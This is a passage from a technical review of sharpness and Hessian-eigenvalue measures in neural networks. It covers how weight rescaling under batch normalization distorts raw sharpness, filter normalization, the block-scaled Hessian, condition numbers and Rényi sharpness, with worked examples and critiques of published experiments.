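Granziol (2020), otherwise a critic of sharpness, argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that rescaling distorts the gradient as badly as the Hessian. Gradient descent still finds good solutions, so he thinks the rescaling argument has little bearing on practice. This is a fair answer to the claim that a quantity is useless if it depends on weight scale. It helps less with comparisons between networks, because gradient descent uses the gradient only to choose the next step from one point, not to compare two separately trained networks.

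Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested the reply in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They trained a small rectifier network on 500 images of handwritten digits, and it reached zero training error at epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 639 they rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9, using the method of Dinh and colleagues, and continued training. Sharpness, which they measured as the largest loss increase within a small box, rose sharply and then quickly fell. The steep gradients briefly pushed the training error above zero before the network returned to nearly the same function. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the rescaling had moved the weights into an "unnatural" region.

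This supports the reply for sharp rescalings of networks without normalization, but not for flat rescalings of normalized networks. A plain gradient step always lengthens scale-invariant weights, so training can correct weights that are too short, but it can't shorten weights that are too long without weight decay.

The same experiment also contains a less contrived example. After epoch 140 the network's classifications stayed the same, yet its sharpness kept falling as the loss went down. Ordinary training thus passed through hundreds of weight settings that classified the images identically and differed in sharpness. (They were not exact equivalents, since the predicted probabilities still changed.)

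Even if training never produces extreme rescalings, comparisons of raw sharpness are unreliable if ordinary training choices change the norm of scale-invariant weights by a modest factor. Doubling that norm, for example, divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four.

### Batch size and weight decay in a VGG network

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed that two common choices, batch size and weight decay, can do this. They re-examined the claim of Keskar and colleagues that large batches lead to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones. They used a 9-layer VGG, a convolutional image classifier without residual connections, with batch normalization after every layer except the last. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten categories, with batches of 128 or 8,192 images and with or without weight decay.

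To compare a small-batch solution $\theta^s$ with a large-batch solution $\theta^l$, they plotted the loss along the straight line between them,

$$f(\alpha) = L\big(\theta^s + \alpha(\theta^l-\theta^s)\big),$$

and looked at how wide the valley was at each end. They included the stored normalization statistics in $\theta$, so that the two ends of the line reproduced the two trained networks.

| Weight decay | Test error, batch size 128 | Test error, batch size 8,192 | Solution that looked sharper |
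|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 11.07% | Large batch |
| 0.0005 | 6.00% | 10.19% | Small batch |

Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked flatter in the plot, as Keskar and colleagues had found. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter. The small-batch solution had the lower test error in both cases, by 3.7 points without weight decay and 4.2 points with it, so the flatter-looking network was the better one only in the first case.

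Li and colleagues traced the reversal to the size of the weights. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so the small-batch run made about 64 times as many updates. Without weight decay, the weights grew steadily, and they grew more in the small-batch run. With weight decay, each update also shrank the weights a little, so the small-batch run ended with smaller weights. The weight norm changed at the same pace per update for both batch sizes. In each case the solution with the smaller weights looked sharper, because a step of a given length disturbs small weights more.

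They found the same problem in ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with residual connections. They compared batches of 128 and 4,096, using both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The small batch had the lower test error in all four comparisons, by 4.7 to 5.7 points.

This evidence is still indirect. The small-batch and large-batch solutions compute different functions, so they are not the equivalent networks the argument describes. The plots also show the loss along a single line and do not measure the largest eigenvalue. But if weight scale caused the reversal, removing its effect should make the reversal disappear.

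### Filter normalization

Li and colleagues removed it by changing the directions in which they plotted the loss. They drew a random Gaussian direction $d$ with one entry for each weight. They then rescaled the part of $d$ that belongs to each filter so that it had the same length as the filter itself. Write $\theta_f$ for the weights of filter $f$ and $d_f$ for the matching part of $d$. The rescaled direction $\tilde d$ then consists of the parts

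$$\tilde d_f = \|\theta_f\|\,\frac{d_f}{\|d_f\|}.$$

In a fully connected layer, the incoming weights of one unit count as a filter. The plot shows $L(\theta+\alpha\tilde d)$ against $\alpha$, with the parameters of the normalization layers held fixed. At $\alpha=0.1$, every filter has moved by a tenth of its length.

Under batch normalization, rescaling a filter doesn't change the plot. If a filter is $c$ times as long, its part of the direction is too, so the perturbed filter is $c(\theta_f+\alpha\tilde d_f)$, which gives the same function as $\theta_f+\alpha\tilde d_f$.

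After this correction, the large-batch solution looked sharper both with and without weight decay, consistent with the test errors, but the difference was much smaller than in the original plots. Weight scale therefore seems to account for the reversal and for much of the apparent difference in width.

Li and colleagues also tried matching the length of each layer instead of each filter. This was less accurate, and in one case the flatter-looking solution had the higher test error. With batch normalization, each filter can have its own scale, so using one factor per layer doesn't correct for differences between filters.

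A filter-normalized plot does not show a corrected version of raw sharpness. Its curvature at $\alpha=0$ is $\tilde d^\top H \tilde d$, and the average of this over random directions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d^\top H \tilde d\big] = \sum_f \frac{\|\theta_f\|^2}{n_f}\operatorname{tr}(H_{ff}),$$

where $f$ runs over the filters, $n_f$ is the number of weights in filter $f$, and $H_{ff}$ is that filter's block of the Hessian. (The terms between different filters average to zero because their random directions are independent.) Each filter contributes its mean curvature times its squared length, so the scale cancels. This is a corrected average-case sharpness, and it can miss a few very steep directions. A filter with 1,000 weights contributes the same amount whether it has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest zero, or 1,000 eigenvalues of one.

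Li and colleagues also warn that a bowl-shaped plot does not prove that the loss curves upward in every direction, because the curvature in a plot along random directions is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The averaging also makes the plots repeatable, and ten random directions gave nearly identical curves for the VGG network.

Filter normalization does not remove every symmetry either. In a rectifier network without normalization, one can multiply a single unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Each filter in the next layer contains just one of those outgoing weights, so using one length per filter cannot correct for the rescaling. Zhang and colleagues point out the same weakness in measures that correct for scale one layer at a time.

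Li and colleagues judged flatness by eye and reported no correlation coefficient. They also compared different architectures and wrote that flatter-looking minima consistently had lower test error. Some of the difference in test error reflects how well the networks fitted the training data. Removing the residual connections from ResNet-56 made its loss surface look chaotic and raised its test error from 5.89% to 13.31%, but its training error also rose, from 0.05% to 6.49%. The generalization gap therefore grew by only about one percentage point, from 5.8 to 6.8.

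### Learning rate, batch size and batch normalization

Kaur and colleagues computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue itself and changed one training choice at a time, without altering the weights by hand. Most of their experiments used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without normalization, and they stopped each run at 99% training accuracy so that the networks fitted the training data equally well. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, they used a small fully connected network on images of clothing.

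| Change in training | Raw sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch size 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch size 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size, in a fixed ratio | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimization, small batch | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimization, large batch | Falls | Does not improve, and can fall |
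| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalization, same learning rate | Stays about the same | Falls at low learning rates, rises at high ones |

Lower sharpness was associated with better generalization in the small-batch runs, but the same reduction in sharpness brought little or no benefit in the large-batch runs. There was also no sharpness threshold below which flatness began to help, since some small-batch and large-batch runs had similar sharpness and very different test accuracy.

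The networks in the first six rows had no normalization layers, so the scale invariance that normalization creates cannot explain those results. Rescaling between layers could in principle have contributed, but Kaur and colleagues did not report the weight norms needed to check.

The learning rate better explained their large-batch results. Full-batch gradient descent typically operates at the edge of stability, where raw sharpness stays near $2/\eta$, and their large-batch networks were close to that value. The learning rate therefore set the sharpness, whether or not it improved test accuracy. The same effect seems to explain the runs with a fixed ratio of learning rate to batch size. When they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size from 100 to 500, sharpness fell throughout training, while test accuracy hardly changed.

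Weight scale could matter in the last row. At a given learning rate, VGG-11 had nearly the same raw sharpness with and without batch normalization, especially with large batches, as the $2/\eta$ rule predicts. (At low learning rates, the normalized network's value is the highest of eight measured between two successive updates, since measurements at the updates themselves can mislead.) In the normalized network, however, the weight norm can hide differences in curvature. If one normalized network would be four times as sharp as another at equal weight norm, but its weight norm is twice as large, the two have the same raw sharpness. Equal raw sharpness is therefore poor evidence that two functions are equally flat in any sense that matters for prediction.

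The scale of the invariant weights cannot directly explain the difference in accuracy, because it has no effect on a trained network's predictions. It could only have affected accuracy during training, by influencing which function the network learned.

Batch normalization also changed the result for sharpness-aware minimization. In normalized VGG-11 networks, a stronger penalty improved test accuracy with large batches as well as small ones, although Kaur and colleagues ran this experiment only once per setting. Because the method uses a fixed perturbation radius, the same penalty setting may affect two normalized networks differently if their weight norms differ.

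Penalizing a quantity can help during training even if that quantity is a poor measure for comparing trained networks, so the success of sharpness-aware minimization does not make raw sharpness a good measure. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction using weight decay. Penalizing the squared weight norm often improves test performance, even though that norm can change a lot while the network's function stays the same.

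### Weight decay and later evidence

Raw sharpness is especially hard to interpret when networks are trained with weight decay, which often improves generalization while making networks sharper. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reported this pattern early on for DenseNet, an image classifier with many connections between layers. Larger batches increased the top eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues had claimed. But networks trained with weight decay or other penalties meant to reduce overfitting tended to have larger eigenvalues and generalize better than networks trained without them.

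Granziol studied the effect in several kinds of network. The most striking result came from a wide residual network with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-100. Its largest eigenvalue was almost 30 times smaller without weight decay than with it, but its validation accuracy was more than five percentage points lower.

The two networks Granziol measured differed in sharpness by a factor of 30 with batch statistics and nearly 1,000 with stored statistics. Shorter weights alone are unlikely to explain both numbers. If the curvature came from scale-invariant weights that differed only in length, a factor of about 5.5 in length would produce the factor of 30. But rescaling changes the curvature of such weights by the same factor in both modes, so the networks would also differ by a factor of 30 with stored statistics.

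Granziol's own explanation relies on the cross-entropy loss, not on normalization. Classifiers usually train on this loss, which for two categories is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct category's score minus the other's. Its second derivative with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct category. This falls from about 0.105 at $m=2$ to 0.0066 at $m=5$. Larger weights can widen the gap between the scores, which flattens the loss even if every classification stays the same. Weight decay limits the gap and keeps the loss more curved.

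He saw this even in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so none of the scale symmetries of deeper networks. On handwritten digits, increasing weight decay from zero to 0.0001 and then 0.0005 raised the largest eigenvalue from 12.26 to 14.17 and 15.84. Validation accuracy also rose, from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%. In a normalized classifier, weight decay can raise the curvature in two ways at once. Smaller filter norms raise it without changing the function, and smaller output-layer weights raise it by making the predictions less confident.

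The choice of optimizer can also break the correlation. Zhang and colleagues produced networks with a wide range of test accuracies by adding deliberately mislabeled examples to the training data. Flatness correlated with better generalization under stochastic gradient descent, although the points were scattered. In small fully connected networks, the correlation broke down with Adam and with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat regions. Adam weakened the correlation less in a ResNet-50.

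Some researchers responded by correcting the Hessian before comparing eigenvalues. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) did so on the grounds that the largest eigenvalue is comparable across training runs only if typical changes of weight scale do not affect it. Others still use the uncorrected largest eigenvalue. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports that an upper bound on this eigenvalue is associated with test performance, a kind of correlation the rescaling argument allows. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) used the eigenvalue to choose among weights saved during a single training run. In one test, the weights with the lowest top eigenvalue had 55.4% accuracy on a second image collection, while those chosen by the study's alternative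 criterion had 56.9%.

Later work has shown that weight scale was only part of the problem. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that regularized networks were often sharper, even on measures designed to ignore rescaling between layers, yet generalized better. Cheng and colleagues adjusted curvature for the size of each weight and found that the adjusted curvature often explained generalization much better when they used larger perturbations and paired it with a measure of the network's complexity.

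## Eigenvalue ratios and condition numbers

Eigenvalue ratios remove the dependence on weight scale only when all weights are multiplied by the same factor. If every weight in a network is scale-invariant, multiplying them all by $c$ divides every Hessian eigenvalue by $c^2$, which cancels in any ratio. The same holds for the gradient covariance $K$, because each gradient is divided by $c$ and $K$ is built from products of two gradients. But normalization also allows each layer, or each filter under batch normalization, to be rescaled by its own factor, and these separate factors do not cancel.

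### Two layers with separate scales

Take two normalized layers with weights $u=(u_1,u_2)$ and $v=(v_1,v_2)$, and the loss

$$L(u,v) = 5\,\frac{u_2^2}{\|u\|^2} + \frac{v_2^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Each fraction is the squared sine of an angle, and the factor 5 makes the loss more sensitive to the direction of $u$ than to the direction of $v$. Every point $u=(c_1,0)$, $v=(c_2,0)$ with positive $c_1$ and $c_2$ is a minimum, and they all give the same function. The Hessian at each point is diagonal, with nonzero eigenvalues $10/c_1^2$ from $u$ and $2/c_2^2$ from $v$.

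| Norms $(c_1,c_2)$ | Eigenvalue from $u$ | Eigenvalue from $v$ | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| $(10,10)$ | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| $(1,10)$ | 10 | 0.02 | 500 |
| $(\sqrt5,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $(10,1)$ | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

Multiplying both layers by ten leaves the ratio at 5, but multiplying only $v$ by ten raises it to 500. Changing the two norms can produce any ratio from 1 upward and can give either layer the larger eigenvalue. At $(10,1)$, for example, the larger eigenvalue comes from $v$.

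The raw ratio still matters for training, because gradient descent with a single learning rate for both layers converges much more slowly near $(1,10)$ than near $(1,1)$. But the ratio depends on both the weights and the training method, so it can't show that one function is better conditioned than another.

Most real networks also have unnormalized parameters, and in these networks even scaling all the normalized weights by a common factor can change the eigenvalue ratio. For example, suppose the loss has an added term $2(p-1)^2$, where $p$ is an unnormalized parameter. This term contributes an eigenvalue of 4 whatever the norms of $u$ and $v$. At norms $(1,1)$ the nonzero eigenvalues are 10, 4 and 2, so the ratio of largest to smallest is 5. At $(10,10)$ they are 0.1, 4 and 0.02, and the ratio is 200.

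### The block-scaled Hessian

The block-scaled Hessian removes the dependence on these norms. Write $w_i$ for the $i$-th group of scale-invariant weights and $H_{ij}$ for the block of second derivatives with respect to groups $i$ and $j$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the entry $\|w_i\|$ for every weight in group $i$ and the entry 1 for every unnormalized parameter. The block-scaled Hessian is

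$$\tilde H = DHD, \qquad\text{with blocks}\qquad \tilde H_{ij} = \|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|\,H_{ij}.$$

Multiplying each group $w_i$ by its own factor $c_i$ changes $H_{ij}$ to $H_{ij}/(c_ic_j)$. It also multiplies $\|w_i\|\|w_j\|$ by $c_ic_j$, so the corresponding block of $\tilde H$ stays the same. A block of $H$ that links group $i$ to an unnormalized parameter is divided by $c_i$, and the factor $\|w_i\|$ in $\tilde H$ cancels this. Blocks that involve only unnormalized parameters do not change. Every entry of $\tilde H$ is therefore the same for all these equivalent networks, and so are its eigenvalues and their ratios. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 10 and 2 at every setting of the norms, or 10, 4 and 2 with the extra parameter, and the ratio of largest to smallest is 5 in both cases.

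Setting $c_i = 1/\|w_i\|$ rescales every scale-invariant group to length one, and the block-scaled Hessian is the ordinary Hessian of the resulting equivalent network. (If the network uses stored batch statistics, those must be rescaled too, and the constant $\epsilon$ makes the equality approximate.) The length of a small sideways step in a unit-length group equals the angle through which the group turns, so the matrix measures curvature per radian.

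A general change of coordinates leads to the same formula. Lange, Helfrich and Ye (2021), in *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training*, write the parameters as $\theta = Pz$ for a fixed matrix $P$. The Hessian with respect to $z$ is $P^\top HP$, and gradient descent on $z$ is equivalent to

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,PP^\top\nabla L(\theta_k).$$

Setting $P=D$, with $D$ held fixed at the current weights, multiplies each group's learning rate by that group's squared norm. The block-scaled ratio therefore describes how fast training would converge with these separate learning rates, while the raw ratio describes convergence with a single learning rate. Block scaling is also a simple case of computing eigenvalues relative to a metric, which is a rule for measuring lengths in weight space.

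Lange and colleagues use a different $P$ to explain why batch normalization speeds up training. If a layer's inputs vary on very different scales, the Hessian for its weights is badly conditioned. For a linear unit with squared error and two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 100, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000. Dividing each input by its standard deviation makes the eigenvalues equal. Lange and colleagues show that, if the gradient through the batch statistics is ignored, one training step with batch normalization is equivalent to a step on an ordinary network with such a $P$. In this account, normalization improves the condition number by changing the coordinates, and the function can stay the same.

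The groups in $D$ have to match the network's symmetry. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are two filters in the same batch-normalized layer. At norms $(1,10)$ the whole layer has norm $\sqrt{101}$, and using that norm for both filters multiplies both eigenvalues by 101, so the ratio stays at 500. Using each filter's own norm gives a ratio of 5. Under layer normalization, one norm per matrix is enough.

Block scaling does not correct for the rescaling symmetry of rectifier networks. The earlier rectifier example had two equivalent minima, one with a nonzero eigenvalue of 2 and the other with a nonzero eigenvalue of about 100. If a normalized layer adds a block-scaled eigenvalue of 10, the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller is 5 at the first minimum and about 10 at the second.

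### Zero eigenvalues and the condition number

Scale-invariant weights have directions of zero curvature, which make the ordinary condition number infinite at a minimum of the loss. The two-layer example has two such directions. Block scaling does not remove them, because multiplying zero curvature by a positive number still gives zero.

The common remedy is to divide by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Lange and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies this for gradient descent close to a minimum. They were considering the symmetry of rectifier networks, but the argument also applies to normalized networks. Minima that differ only by rescaling form a continuous surface along which the loss has no curvature. Gradient descent can reach this surface at any point, so they measure the distance from the current weights $\theta_k$ to the nearest minimum $\theta_k^*$. The line between these two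 points is perpendicular to the surface, so the flat directions contribute nothing to the error.

The theorem assumes that the loss has continuous third derivatives and that the symmetry directions are the only ones with zero curvature. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$, training that starts close enough to the surface satisfies

$$\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_{k+1}^*\| \le (r+\varepsilon)\,\|\theta_k-\theta_k^*\|, \qquad r = \max\big(|1-\eta\lambda_{\min}^*|,\ |1-\eta\lambda_{\max}|\big),$$

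where $\lambda_{\min}^*$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue at $\theta_k^*$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. The best learning rate gives $r=(\kappa^*-1)/(\kappa^*+1)$, with $\kappa^*=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}^*$. This is the familiar formula for a quadratic bowl, with the zero eigenvalues left out.

In the two-layer example, $r$ is 0.667 at norms $(1,1)$ and 0.996 at $(1,10)$. Cutting the distance to the surface by a factor of 100 takes about 12 steps at the first point and about 1,150 at the second. The theorem gives a good reason to ignore the zeros, but it doesn't make $\kappa^*$ comparable between networks, because $\kappa^*$ varies across the surface.

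In practice, large networks also violate the assumption about flat directions. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) estimated the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for several image classifiers and found more than 99.99% of them close to zero for most of training. One of these classifiers, a ResNet-32, has 460,000 parameters but only about 1,100 filters, so the scale of the filters can account for only a small part of these near-zero eigenvalues.

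Many eigenvalues are near zero, so the smallest "nonzero" one depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, and the effect of that cutoff depends on weight scale. At norms $(1,20)$, the two-layer example has nonzero eigenvalues 10 and 0.005, with a ratio of 2,000. A researcher who treats everything below 0.01 as zero would keep only one eigenvalue and report a ratio of 1. The dropped eigenvalues can also matter in total. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, in a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalization, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero contributed almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values.

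The eigenvalue ratio can also become very large when training stops slightly short of a minimum. Take the simpler loss $w_2^2/\|w\|^2$ at a point with norm one, 0.01 radians from the minimum. The loss there is only 0.0001, but the eigenvalue that is zero at the minimum is about $-0.0002$, while the other is about 2. Dividing the larger by the smaller and ignoring the sign gives a condition number of about 10,000. This number grows without limit as training approaches the minimum, although the network hardly changes.

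Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the small eigenvalues by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the $k$-th largest, where $k$ is the number of categories. Earlier work had found roughly $k-1$ unusually large eigenvalues in small classifiers, so a large ratio means that the loss curves much more sharply in a few directions than in the rest. The ratio is easier to measure than a condition number, but rescaling layers separately can still change it.

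### The gradient covariance with and without batch normalization

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, used eigenvalue ratios to argue that batch normalization improves conditioning only when the learning rate is high. In their model of early training, the largest eigenvalue grows until a break-even point, where the steps begin to overshoot along the steepest direction. With a higher learning rate, training reaches this point at a lower curvature. Overshooting limits the other eigenvalues less than the largest, so the researchers expected a higher learning rate to also make the spectrum more even.

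They tested this mainly on the gradient covariance $K$, dividing its smallest nonzero eigenvalue by its largest, so values nearer to 1 mean better conditioning. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Without normalization, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the peak of the largest eigenvalue of $K$ from 3.30 to 0.68 and raised the peak ratio from 0.24 to 0.37. Raw sharpness peaked at 211 with the lower learning rate and 26 with the higher one, not far from the corresponding $2/\eta$ values of 200 and 20.

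They then added batch normalization after each layer and compared a run of this network at a low learning rate with a run of the original. The table includes the length of a mini-batch gradient $g$ divided by the length of $g_5$, its projection onto the top five eigenvectors of $K$. A value of 1 would mean the whole gradient lies in the span of those five eigenvectors.

| Quantity during training | With batch normalization, $\eta=0.001$ | Without, $\eta=0.01$ |
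|---|---|---|
| Peak of the largest eigenvalue of $K$ | 12.05 | 3.30 |
| Peak of the smallest-to-largest ratio | 0.343 | 0.24 |
| Range of $\Vert g\Vert/\Vert g_5\Vert$ | 1.37 to 1.90 | 1.09 to 2.02 |

Jastrzębski and colleagues compared these differences with the effect of a learning rate of 1.0 in the normalized network and concluded that the smoothing others had credited to batch normalization alone requires a high learning rate. But the two runs differ in both normalization and learning rate. By the ratio they used, the normalized network was also slightly better conditioned, even at a tenth of the learning rate.

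Rescaling layers separately can change all three quantities. The largest eigenvalue can change even when all layers are rescaled by the same factor. If the top eigenvector of the normalized network lies in its scale-invariant weights, multiplying those weights by 1.9 would lower the largest eigenvalue from 12.05 to 3.30 without changing any predictions.

The smallest-to-largest ratio is only slightly more robust. A factor common to both eigenvalues would cancel if there were no unnormalized parameters. But if the largest and smallest eigenvalues come from different layers, a 20% change in the relative norm of those layers is enough to change the ratio from 0.343 to 0.24.

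The share of the gradient in the top directions also changes when a layer's weights are rescaled. The values in the table mean that the top five directions held between 28% and 53% of the squared gradient with batch normalization, and between 25% and 84% without it. Suppose a gradient has equal components in two normalized layers, and the top eigenvector of $K$ points along one of those components. That direction holds half of the squared gradient. Multiplying the other layer's weights by ten divides its gradient by ten, which raises the top direction's share to 99%.

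Jastrzębski and colleagues do not correct for weight norm in the main experiments or in any of the eight appendices. They do track the length of the learned scales $\gamma$ in the last normalization layer, which fell at first with learning rates of 0.1 and 1.0. They suggest this fall is one way that high learning rates lead to better-conditioned regions. But $\gamma$ acts after the normalization, so its length doesn't indicate the norms of the filters before it.

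The missing weight norms also make the effect of the learning rate harder to interpret. In the normalized network, the largest eigenvalue of $K$ started high and then fell at every learning rate except the lowest. This fits the break-even model, but it would also happen if larger steps increased the norms of the scale-invariant weights. Measuring these norms would help distinguish the two explanations.

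The ratios are also hard to compare because of how they estimated the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Computing all of $K$ would have taken too much computation, so for CIFAR-10 they used 25 mini-batch gradients, which give at most 24 nonzero eigenvalues, and took the smallest. This explains why the ratios look so mild, with 0.24 corresponding to a condition number of only about 4. The estimate depends on the number of gradients. If the gradient noise were spread evenly over 100 directions, the true ratio would be 1, but random-matrix theory predicts an estimate of about 0.11 from 25 gradients and 0.03 from 50. Using 25 gradients throughout keeps the comparisons consistent, but the resulting ratio doesn't give the condition number of the full matrix.

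They also left testing the Hessian's own ratio to future work, so the evidence about the conditioning of the loss surface comes mostly from $K$, whose top eigenvalues tend to resemble the Hessian's. Batch size had less regular effects than learning rate. In the normalized network, smaller batches generally acted like higher learning rates, but the smallest batch, of 10 images, had a worse peak ratio than larger ones.

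### Changing only the batch statistics

Ghorbani and colleagues were more careful about scale, arguing that a study of batch normalization needs at least a measure that doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same factor. They also tried normalizing individual weight matrices and filters, but some components of the gradient became extremely large. For a scale-invariant filter, the gradient after normalization doesn't depend on the filter's original length, so these large components could reflect real sensitivity to the filter's direction.

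The first comparison was between networks with and without batch normalization. In a ResNet-32 without it, the ratio of the largest to the $k$-th largest Hessian eigenvalue was consistently higher, and almost all of the gradient lay in the span of the top ten Hessian eigenvectors. With batch normalization, the ratio was much lower and the gradient was much less concentrated in those eigenvectors. However, the two networks have different symmetries, so differences in the relative norms of their layers could account for part of the gap.

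A second experiment compared two training runs of the same ResNet-32 with batch normalization, one using the usual mini-batch statistics and the other using statistics for the whole training set. The parameters had the same scale in both networks, and their largest Hessian eigenvalues were about equal throughout training. Yet the network with whole-dataset statistics trained far more slowly, and a few of its eigenvalues were far larger than the rest.

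This is better evidence than the comparison by Jastrzębski and colleagues. A difference in overall weight scale can't explain the result, and the experiment shows that two networks with equal raw sharpness can train at very different speeds. The weight scales of individual layers could still differ between the networks, and a block-scaled ratio would have settled whether these differences mattered.

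The learning rate is a more serious problem. Ghorbani and colleagues had to divide it by 100 when they used whole-dataset statistics, which would slow training by itself. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that low learning rates also lead to a more uneven spectrum, so some of the outlying eigenvalues may come from the learning rate. But a lower learning rate should also have allowed a higher top eigenvalue, and the top eigenvalues of the two networks were nearly the same.

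The Hessians may also differ in how they treat the normalization statistics. Training with whole-dataset statistics began with 400 steps at a learning rate of zero, to let the statistics settle from their default values. This suggests that the statistics were running averages, which act as constants when the loss is differentiated. If so, the loss can curve in the direction that changes a filter's length, as it can with stored statistics.

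### Rényi sharpness

A ratio of two eigenvalues ignores all the others. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, instead measure how evenly the curvature is spread over the whole spectrum. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results $p_i=\lambda_i/\operatorname{tr}(H)$ are nonnegative and add up to one, like probabilities. They then compute the Rényi entropy, which is large when the shares are nearly equal and zero when one eigenvalue holds everything:

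$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad \alpha>0,\ \alpha\ne1.$$

Rényi sharpness is the negative Rényi entropy, $-H_\alpha$, so an uneven spectrum counts as sharp. The order $\alpha$ determines which eigenvalues matter most. As $\alpha$ grows, the entropy approaches the logarithm of an ordinary eigenvalue ratio, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which again requires deciding what counts as zero. For values of $\alpha$ between these limits, exact zeros add nothing to the sum, so the measure stays finite where the condition number does not. The overall level of curvature has no effect, so a network whose nonzero eigenvalues are all 1,000 has the same Rényi sharpness as one with the same number of nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 0.001.

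Zhang and colleagues define the measure for one layer at a time and prove that it doesn't change when layers of a rectifier network are rescaled by factors whose product is one. This holds because multiplying a layer by $c$ divides all the eigenvalues of its Hessian block by $c^2$, and dividing by the trace cancels that factor. The same calculation works for a normalized layer whose weights are all multiplied by the same factor.

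They note that the result does not extend to the Hessian of the whole network. With $\alpha=2$, the two-layer example has a whole-network Rényi sharpness of $-0.325$ at norms $(1,1)$, $-0.004$ at $(1,10)$ and $-0.693$ at $(\sqrt5,1)$. They show that, if the Hessian blocks between layers are ignored, the whole-network value depends on each layer's share of the trace, which changes when the layers are rescaled separately.

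Even the single-layer measure is not fully invariant under batch normalization, where each filter has its own scale. If $u$ and $v$ are two filters in one layer, the three values above are the Rényi sharpness of that layer. This dependence on filter scale limits the measure for ResNets, which made up five of the six main test networks. Applying the same formula to a block-scaled Hessian with one norm per filter would give $-0.325$ in all three cases.

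Zhang and colleagues also derive bounds on the test loss that contain Rényi sharpness, but these bounds give the measure little support. One depends on the entropy only through the factor $\exp(-H_\alpha/n)$, where $n$ is the number of weights in the layer. Since the entropy is at most $\log n$, it can change this factor by no more than about 0.0014% in a layer with a million weights. The derivation also treats the trace as a constant, because rescaling a layer can give the trace any value. But the same rescaling changes the volume of the neighborhood around the minimum, which also appears in the bound. The two changes cancel, so fixing the trace only moves the dependence on scale into the volume.

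Both bounds start from the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant and rise with it, so we would expect this quantity to correlate positively with the generalization gap. When Zhang and colleagues measured it for whole networks, the correlation was negative in all six test cases, from $-0.20$ to $-0.61$.

The experimental results are more encouraging, with Rényi sharpness correlating more strongly with the generalization gap across six cases than the trace, the weight norm and several perturbation-based measures did. The cases were ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ResNets on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet image collection. Zhang and colleagues varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and compared only networks with the same architecture. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put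 all the networks in the same order and $-1$ if the orders are opposite. Rényi sharpness also did well on 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and on 72 classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

This advantage may come partly from how they chose $\alpha$. For each result, they tried many orders and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which tends to inflate the correlation even for a measure with no predictive value. They chose the radius for the perturbation-based measures in the same way, from 13 values, but the trace and the weight norm have no setting to tune. However, fixed orders of 0.5 and 1.5 also worked fairly consistently across the six main cases. Choosing $\alpha$ on one set of networks and measuring the correlation on another would be more convincing.

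They also built a training method that penalizes an approximation to Rényi sharpness. A ResNet-56 trained this way on CIFAR-100 reached 75.71% test accuracy, compared with 72.60% for stochastic gradient descent, 74.86% for sharpness-aware minimization and 75.20% for a variant of sharpness-aware minimization that adapts to the size of the weights. A ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet reached 63.33%, compared with 62.56% for the adaptive variant. Tuning could explain some of the smaller gains, because the new method's settings differed from network to network, while sharpness-aware minimization and its adaptive variant each kept the same settings across the networks trained on a given CIFAR dataset.

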